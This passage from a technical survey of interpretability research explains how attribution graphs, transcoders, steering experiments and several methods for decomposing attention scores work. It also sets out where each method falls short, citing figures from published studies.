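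Frozen denominators are unlikely to be the only cause of the magnitude errors. The errors were worse for larger transcoder dictionaries, but the replacement model freezes the denominators in the same way whatever the dictionary's size. Another possible cause is that a transcoder learns to match an MLP's output on ordinary text, so it may not respond to an artificial change as the MLP would.

This test can't detect errors from frozen attention, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model too. Some evidence suggests that such errors matter. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features that made certain heads attend to "Sally", they had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to change the answer. They suspect that other heads compensated by attending where they had not before. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got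 the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many. Freezing attention can therefore make a model look more sensitive to an intervention than it is.

### Suppressed features

A graph contains only the features that are active on its prompt, but sometimes an output depends on a feature staying inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Explaining why the model makes up an answer to a particular question requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

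Suppose such a feature has a threshold of 4. The question adds 6 to its pre-activation, and a feature for a famous name subtracts 5. The total of 1 is below the threshold, so the feature stays at zero and doesn't appear in the graph. The edge of −5 doesn't appear either, although without it the feature would have a magnitude of 6 and could change the answer.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, so freezing isn't the obstacle in this case. The hard part is choosing the feature from tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about the unknown "Michael Batkin" and looked for features that were active for only some of them. They also suggest removing active features to see which inactive ones become active.

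The problem was still open later in 2025, when five research groups reviewed work on attribution graphs in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that the graphs explain why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave another way. They list finding the important suppressive edges as future work.

### Amplification chains

Chains of similar features, such as the seven-step path of Copenhagen features, may keep old information readable as the residual stream grows. The graph shows the links in such a chain but not the growth, because each normalization denominator appears only as a constant in the edge weights.

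Long chains also make a graph fragile, because the reader can't trace information back past a feature that the transcoders miss. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this risk by shortening the chains. For an analogy about capitals, they cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

But the shorter graph may hide part of the computation. In the graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph gives the right answer by a different mechanism from the model's.

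*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this failure in a toy model that computes Boolean functions with a known circuit. The transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps that gave the same outputs. An accompanying LessWrong post reports that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

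### Error nodes

Error nodes send input to later features but have no inputs themselves, so tracing stops when it reaches one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. Errors can be much more prominent on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace the refusal to its origin. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found that in many graphs, errors prevent the important circuits from being traced.

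The error terms always make the output match, so they can also hide that the transcoders no longer fit the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes experiments that edited one fact in a model but kept the transcoders from before the edit. The experiments measured the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features instead of starting at error nodes. The median score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about other facts.

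### Predicting the effect of removing a feature

Despite these gaps, attribution graphs predict many effects in real models fairly well. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much one node influences another. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the rescaled edges along each path between the two nodes and add up the products. For example, if B gets half of its input from A, and C gets 60 per cent of its input from B and 10 per cent directly from A, then the influence of A on C is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4.

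On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed relative to their original activations. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72 (1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated). Relatively few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge to the logit or its activation magnitude did.

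A correlation between rankings doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right. It also doesn't test whether one feature raises or lowers another, because the researchers used absolute values on both sides. Their interventions kept the attention patterns fixed and overwrote the MLP outputs in the feature's own layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary.

Mazur and colleagues ran a stricter test on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. They took the 30 most influential features from each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time in the original model, and let the rest of the model respond, including its attention layers. The correlation between a feature's predicted influence and the effect of removing it averaged 0.68 in graphs that explain image features and 0.55 in graphs that explain text features. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Features with similar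 predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their real effects, especially when the predicted influence was small or moderate. The graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

These results support using influence to choose which features to test further, but not to estimate the size of a single effect. The similarity between 0.68 and 0.72 doesn't show that freezing attention is harmless, because the two studies used different kinds of models, transcoders and interventions.

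### Steering experiments

Steering means changing features on purpose and checking whether the output moves as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size stayed about right while the last digit changed, which supports the idea of separate paths. The new last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the graph did not predict the exact answer.

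Some successes in such experiments are nearly automatic. If the graph has a direct edge from A to B, an intervention on A with frozen attention acts through the same fixed weights as the edge, so B has to change in nearly the predicted way. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the intervention ends at the layer where B reads its input. The experiment mainly tests whether the change in B then affects C and the output as the graph predicts.

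Hanna and Ameisen tested such a longer path in Qwen-3 models, where features for "accountant" feed features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. On prompts where the models had failed, multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. When they held all other features fixed, these effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features hurt about as often as it helped. The intermediate features therefore carry much of the effect, as the graph indicates.

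Steering often requires multiplying a feature's activation by a negative number instead of zero, and even −1 can be too weak. In the acronym example, multiplying a feature for saying "A" as the second letter by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues had to multiply it by −5. To add a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often used values well above its typical range. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also tried different ranges of layers and usually reported the range with the largest effect.

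Large changes to a feature's activation make the result of an intervention harder to interpret. Setting a feature to −5 times its usual value puts the model in a state that the recorded normalization denominators and attention weights no longer describe. If the output changes in the expected direction, this supports the predicted sign of the effect but gives little evidence about its strength on the original prompt.

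### Independent tests

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) tested whether changing features from attribution graphs can change a specific answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. They then suppressed features related to one state and amplified those for another, without freezing attention. In one case, this changed the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul.

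To choose the features, the researchers grouped them by the concept each one responded to on a few related prompts. Exchanging these groups produced the intended capital for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs of states. Exchanging the same number of random features worked for 0.7 per cent, and exchanging the features with the most influence in the graphs worked for 4.2 per cent. The influential features may have done badly because many of them have a role that both prompts require, such as promoting the name of some capital, so influence alone doesn't show what a feature contributes.

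The success rate was 78 per cent for naming a book's author from one of its characters, but only 19 per cent for naming a picture's painter. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several combinations of feature groups for each pair and searched for a multiplier that worked, though they also searched over multipliers for the random features. They consider frozen attention a plausible reason for some of the failures, because the graphs they used to choose features contain no attention circuits.

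In three of the four subject areas, random features weakened the original answer more than the chosen ones did. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence for a graph, much weaker than replacing it with a specific other answer.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used a different control. For each prompt, they made one graph for the next token and another for a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the predicted token in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and barely affected the probe. Removing those found only in the probe's graph often lowered the probe's score and usually left the token unchanged, but for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B it changed the token in 25 per cent of cases. Each graph evidently included features that affected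 its own target. But the researchers removed whole sets of features at once, so the result doesn't confirm any single edge.

Several groups have built their own versions of the method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these versions reproduced many of the original findings and produced graphs that generally made sense, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable.

### How to read an edge weight

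An edge of 3 from one feature to another means that, on the graph's prompt, the first feature supplied 3 units of the second's pre-activation directly, rather than through other features. That is twice the contribution of an edge of 1.5 into the same target, but edges into different targets are not directly comparable, because 3 units may be most of one feature's input and a small part of another's.

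A feature can have influence even where the graph shows no edge, as the word "National" in the acronym example illustrates. The edges that do appear describe the model's computation on one prompt, not a general rule. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

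In the frozen model, doubling a feature doubles its direct contribution to a later feature's pre-activation. In the real model, the denominator changes as well. Suppose that a feature is perpendicular to everything else at its position and makes up a share q of the squared length there. If we multiply the feature by k and keep the attention weights and all other features fixed, its edge to a later feature at the same position becomes

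new edge = old edge × k / √(1 + (k² − 1)q)

The table compares this with the frozen prediction.

| Feature multiplied by | Frozen prediction | Edge multiplied by, if q is 1% | Edge multiplied by, if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.49 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.09 | 3.03 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.95 | 3.13 |

Doubling an ordinary feature's magnitude nearly doubles its direct contribution. But when the magnitude is multiplied by 20, the frozen prediction is more than twice the true value, even for a feature that accounts for only 1 per cent of the squared length of the vector being normalized. If the feature also affects the attention scores, the true edge may grow faster than predicted, or it may shrink.

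The effect on the output is even less proportional, because other features respond too. In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, successful multipliers clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Lower values could leave the original answer in place, and higher ones sometimes disrupted the text.

Thresholds can make removing a feature and doubling it have very different effects, even in the frozen model. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 4 receives edges of 3 and 2. Their sum, 5, is above the threshold and becomes the feature's activation. Doubling the source of the first edge raises the activation by 3, to 8. Removing that source leaves an input of 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 5, to zero. Removing the source of the second edge instead also lowers the activation by 5, although that edge is only 2.

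## Explaining attention patterns by pairs of features

A frozen attribution graph shows what an attention head copied, but not why the head attended to the position it copied from. The attention score can explain much of this. It is a sum over pairs of query-side and key-side features, so researchers can rank the pairs by how much each adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution and used it to fill gaps in their attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

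### From vectors to pairs

The method uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. At each position, the autoencoder writes the vector as a sum of features, a constant bias vector b and a reconstruction error e. Let W stand for W_Qᵀ W_K, and divide every term by the normalization denominator recorded at its position. The score is then

score(t, u) = (Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + b + eₜ)ᵀ W (Σⱼ a′ⱼdⱼ + b + eᵤ)

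Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part, and these terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and label each feature with a description. Terms that contain an error have no full description, so a score that comes mainly from such terms remains unexplained.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) find the pairs without sparse autoencoders, by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts. A score is high when a query and a key line up within one of these parts. In large language models, they find parts for semantic categories and for binding, which links items in a text that belong together.

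### Which heads carried an edge

A list of pairs explains the score of one head, but an edge in an attribution graph combines the contributions of many heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which divide an edge among the heads that carried it. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the loading of one head is

loading = aₛ aₜ (dₜᵀ W_O W_V dₛ) × attention weight

where the matrices belong to that head and the weight is the one that the target's position gives to the source's position. Suppose the magnitudes are 5 and 2 and the product in brackets is 0.3. A head with a weight of 0.9 then has a loading of 2.7, and a head with the same product but a weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.15. The pairs behind the first head's score are the ones worth examining.

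This formula works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and information can pass through many different sequences of heads between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can, at each layer, either skip the heads or go through one of them, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 routes. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

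Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge runs between neighbouring layers. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge, but chains of heads no longer can. The team also considered sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, but with both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. The drawback of using residual stream features is that edges through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are. These edges may therefore hold only for the prompt at hand or be hard to interpret.

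### Aunt Sally, antonyms and multiple choice

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the frozen graph showed only that the model copied "Sally". Head loadings showed that the copying came from a small set of heads, whose scores came from two kinds of match, one favouring names of any sort and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the QK circuits of these heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

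This match works only if the "Sally" position has information from the word before it. A different group of heads supplies that information by copying "Aunt" forward one position. Their scores came mostly from "first name" features at the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." at the key. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which should matter when a text contains several titled names, because each name has to attend to its own title.

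When the researchers removed the aunt and uncle features, other heads seemed to compensate, which is why the experiment needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the rest. QK attribution explains where each head attended in the original run, but it doesn't predict this compensation.

Several independent matches can contribute to the same attention score. For example, when a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the query match features for "token after Mary" at the key. Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. If a single match had produced both strong pairs, the mixed pairs would have been strong too.

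The antonym prompt was the French *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (The opposite of "small" is "), which the model completes with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and the researchers suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite. They used head loadings to confirm that a limited group of heads carries these edges. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

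For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the important key-side features represented a correct answer. They combined with the query-side bias, which is present on every prompt, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. They also combined with query-side features for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer, which strengthens the tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

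In another example, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if a banana is yellow, or if it is red. The features behind "yes" and "no" received input from similar features at "banana", but through different heads. In one group of heads, the "yellow" and "banana" pair raised the attention score and the "red" and "banana" pair lowered it. In the other group, the signs were reversed. Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, which changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

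### What the list of pairs leaves out

QK attribution explains attention scores, not the attention weights that softmax computes from them. A pair that adds the same amount to every score can therefore rank first in the list and have no effect on the weights. Softmax also mostly cancels terms that combine a query-side feature with the key-side bias, because these terms differ between positions only through the normalization denominators and any position encoding. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to find the pairs that kept attention away from a competing position.

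The normalization denominators also remain unexplained. The terms add up to the score only if the denominators at the query and key positions stay at their recorded values, so the list has no term for a feature that changes attention by changing a denominator.

The case studies show that the method can explain attention where frozen graphs could not, and the interventions support several of the explanations. Kamath and colleagues present a few chosen prompts and report no success rate, so the case studies don't show how often the method succeeds.

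### Attribution through the softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that attributes a single attention weight instead of a score. It needs no sparse autoencoder because it gets its directions from a singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix. The directions come in pairs, one for queries and one for keys. ACC++ then splits the output of each earlier attention head or MLP layer into one part for each direction. The paper calls these parts signals.

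Let cᵢⱼ be the amount that query-side signal i adds to the score of position j. Adding up all the signals gives the exact scores zⱼ. Now multiply all the scores by a number r that rises from 0 to 1, and let sⱼ(r) be the attention weights at each stage. Integrated gradients gives signal i the following credit for the weight on position u:

creditᵢ = ∫₀¹ sᵤ(r) (cᵢᵤ − Σⱼ sⱼ(r) cᵢⱼ) dr

The sum inside the brackets accounts for competition between positions. It is the attention-weighted average of what the signal adds to each position's score. A signal gets positive credit only if it generally adds more than this average to position u's score, and a signal that raises every score equally gets no credit. The credits add up to the final weight minus 1/n, the equal weight that each of the n positions has when r is 0.

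Take three positions and three signals that together produce scores of (7, 6, 5), and ask what explains the first position's weight of 0.67.

| Signal | Added to the three scores | Credit for the first weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5, 5) | 0 |
| B | (2, 0, 0) | 0.48 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | −0.15 |

Ranking by contribution to the first score would put A at the top and give C zero. The credits instead show that B is the cause and that C supports a competing score. They add up to 0.33, which is the weight of 0.67 minus the equal share of 0.33.

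ACC++ then removes signals one at a time, starting with the highest credit, and recomputes the true softmax after each removal. It stops when the attention weight falls below a threshold, typically 2.5 times the equal share. The removed signals form the explanation. ACC++ runs this procedure separately for queries and keys. For keys, it removes a signal from all visible positions at once, because each position affects the softmax denominator. To build a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats the search for every head it reaches. It needs data from only one forward pass of the model.

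An earlier version of the method replaced the softmax with a linear substitute and produced much larger circuits. On prompts where the model must name the person who receives something, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 in the earlier version to 215 in the newer one for Gemma-2 2B, and from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 Small. The newer version also defines its signals more narrowly, so the change in how it treats the softmax is not the only reason for the reduction. Most of the selected signals used a single direction. Removing or boosting the selected signals changed task performance much more than doing the same to random signals, although it hardly changed the residual stream.

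The signals can also show different reasons for the same kind of attention. In GPT-2 Small, one head copies the recipient's name in texts such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head attends to that mark. When the recipient's name comes first, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same heads for different languages, but partly different signals.

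The researchers had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By this standard, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The test checks only whether a description does better than chance, so it doesn't measure how good the description is.

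ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so its circuits are incomplete wherever an MLP is important. Its threshold is a rule of thumb, and lowering it gives larger circuits. Splitting a normalized vector into the outputs of separate components requires treating the denominator as fixed. The method explains the attention weight on one position, so it doesn't show whether another position would have supplied the same content.

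### Four parts of an attention score

Some terms can be set aside before ranking because softmax nearly always cancels them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies them while working toward compact proofs. A compact proof bounds a model's loss and takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. A better understanding of the model should allow a shorter proof.

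The paper subtracts the average activation at each position and trains a crosscoder on the remainder. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder whose features describe several layers at once. Each vector is then the sum of an average part, which is the same for all texts, and the features in the current text. Multiplying out the attention score gives four terms.

| Query part | Key part | What the term captures | Effect of softmax |
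|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | The head's preference for certain positions | Remains where it differs between positions |
| Average | Features | Tokens that attract attention from any query | Remains |
| Features | Average | Queries that raise or lower scores in general | Mostly cancels |
| Features | Features | Matches between a particular query and key | Remains |

The third term mostly cancels because the average key usually interacts with a query feature in about the same way at every position. The second term resembles the general tendency to attend to correct answers in the multiple-choice example, where the query-side bias serves as the average.

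The fourth term splits into pairs of features. Each pair has a coefficient that depends only on the weights and the crosscoder, so one can calculate it in advance and multiply it by the two features' magnitudes on any text. In one example, a single pair was much stronger than all the others. If this were typical, a short list of pairs could describe a head well, but one example from a small model is little evidence that it is.

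The crosscoders took less than three hours to train on one graphics processor, but the model, which writes simple children's stories, has only 33 million parameters. The paper doesn't analyze LayerNorm and suggests working with models that have had it removed, such as Heimersheim's version of GPT-2. It also leaves the OV circuit for later and doesn't give a complete proof for attention.

### Training for fewer connections

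Instead of explaining thousands of interactions, one can retrain a model to use fewer of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every pair of query and key positions in each head. The gate is either open or closed, and it opens with a probability that rises with the dot product of query and key:

output(t) = Σᵤ gate(t, u) × weight(t, u) × W_O W_V x̂ᵤ

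Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a chosen target. The attention weights still come from an ordinary softmax over all visible positions. A closed gate blocks a position's content but leaves its score in the softmax denominator, so that position still reduces the weights on the others.

The gates also let a head copy nothing, which reduces the need for an attention sink. In the sparse version of GPT-2, attention to the first token dropped sharply after the third layer and was close to zero from the sixth layer on, but it stayed high in the original.

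After training, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its possible connections between positions and OLMo-7B used 0.44 per cent. The targets allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo-7B. The training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B on one modern graphics processor.

The researchers measured the sixteenfold reduction in query-key pairs per edge on ten attribution graphs. They blocked the paths through one connection at a time and recorded the change in the edge. Skipping closed gates, which contribute exactly zero, cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

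For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 per cent of the "large" features' influence on the answer "small", whereas in the original GPT-2 it took more than forty heads to carry that share. The five heads' keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large", and their queries mostly on features for text in quotation marks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "opposite" features on the query side had changed the answer. The two models may therefore divide the same task differently between queries and keys, although the prompts were also in different languages.

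A simpler circuit in the sparse model doesn't necessarily explain the original model. For two tasks, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Individual attention connections overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. The method therefore suits people willing to use the retrained model in place of the original. Its attribution graphs still freeze normalization and attention, so explaining why a gate opened or a weight was high requires a separate analysis of queries and keys.

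### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) keeps the original model and decomposes its weights. Each weight matrix is expressed as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours decompositions in which only a few subcomponents matter on any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. An adversarial search looks for combinations whose removal does change it.

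Suppose that subcomponent c of the query matrix reads direction V_c and writes U_c, and that subcomponent k of the key matrix reads V_k and writes U_k. In one head, with R standing for the rotation that encodes the distance between the positions, the score is

score(t, u) = Σ_c Σ_k (x̂ₜ·V_c) (U_cᵀ R U_k) (x̂ᵤ·V_k)

The outer factors measure how strongly the text activates each subcomponent, and the weights and the distance determine the middle factor. One subcomponent can extend across all the heads in a layer, so a single pair can explain a behaviour that several heads share. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents were in use, giving 720 possible pairs for the whole layer.

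One of these pairs makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Both of its subcomponents matter on more than 96 per cent of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words, but mainly at longer distances.

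Another query subcomponent is strongly active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its activation usually affects the output in "it is" and "there is" but not in "he is", even though it can be large in all three, because its two main partners on the key side respond to words like "it" and "there". The match is imprecise, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Like QK attribution, this method splits attention scores rather than attention weights. Removing a pair and recomputing the softmax shows how the attention pattern changes, but the pair's contribution to the score doesn't include the competition between positions in the softmax. The vectors x̂ are already normalized, so the formula doesn't account for their normalization denominators either. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to follow information from layer to layer, but they warn that gradients can underestimate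 effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

Each model needs its own decomposition, and researchers have so far applied the method only to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. With all the subcomponents in place, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Scaling each subcomponent by its estimated importance for the input raised the loss to 2.99, which the original model had reached after about 9 per cent of its training. The adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changed the output drastically. The divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. An explanation that omits these subcomponents can therefore miss part of what the model computes.
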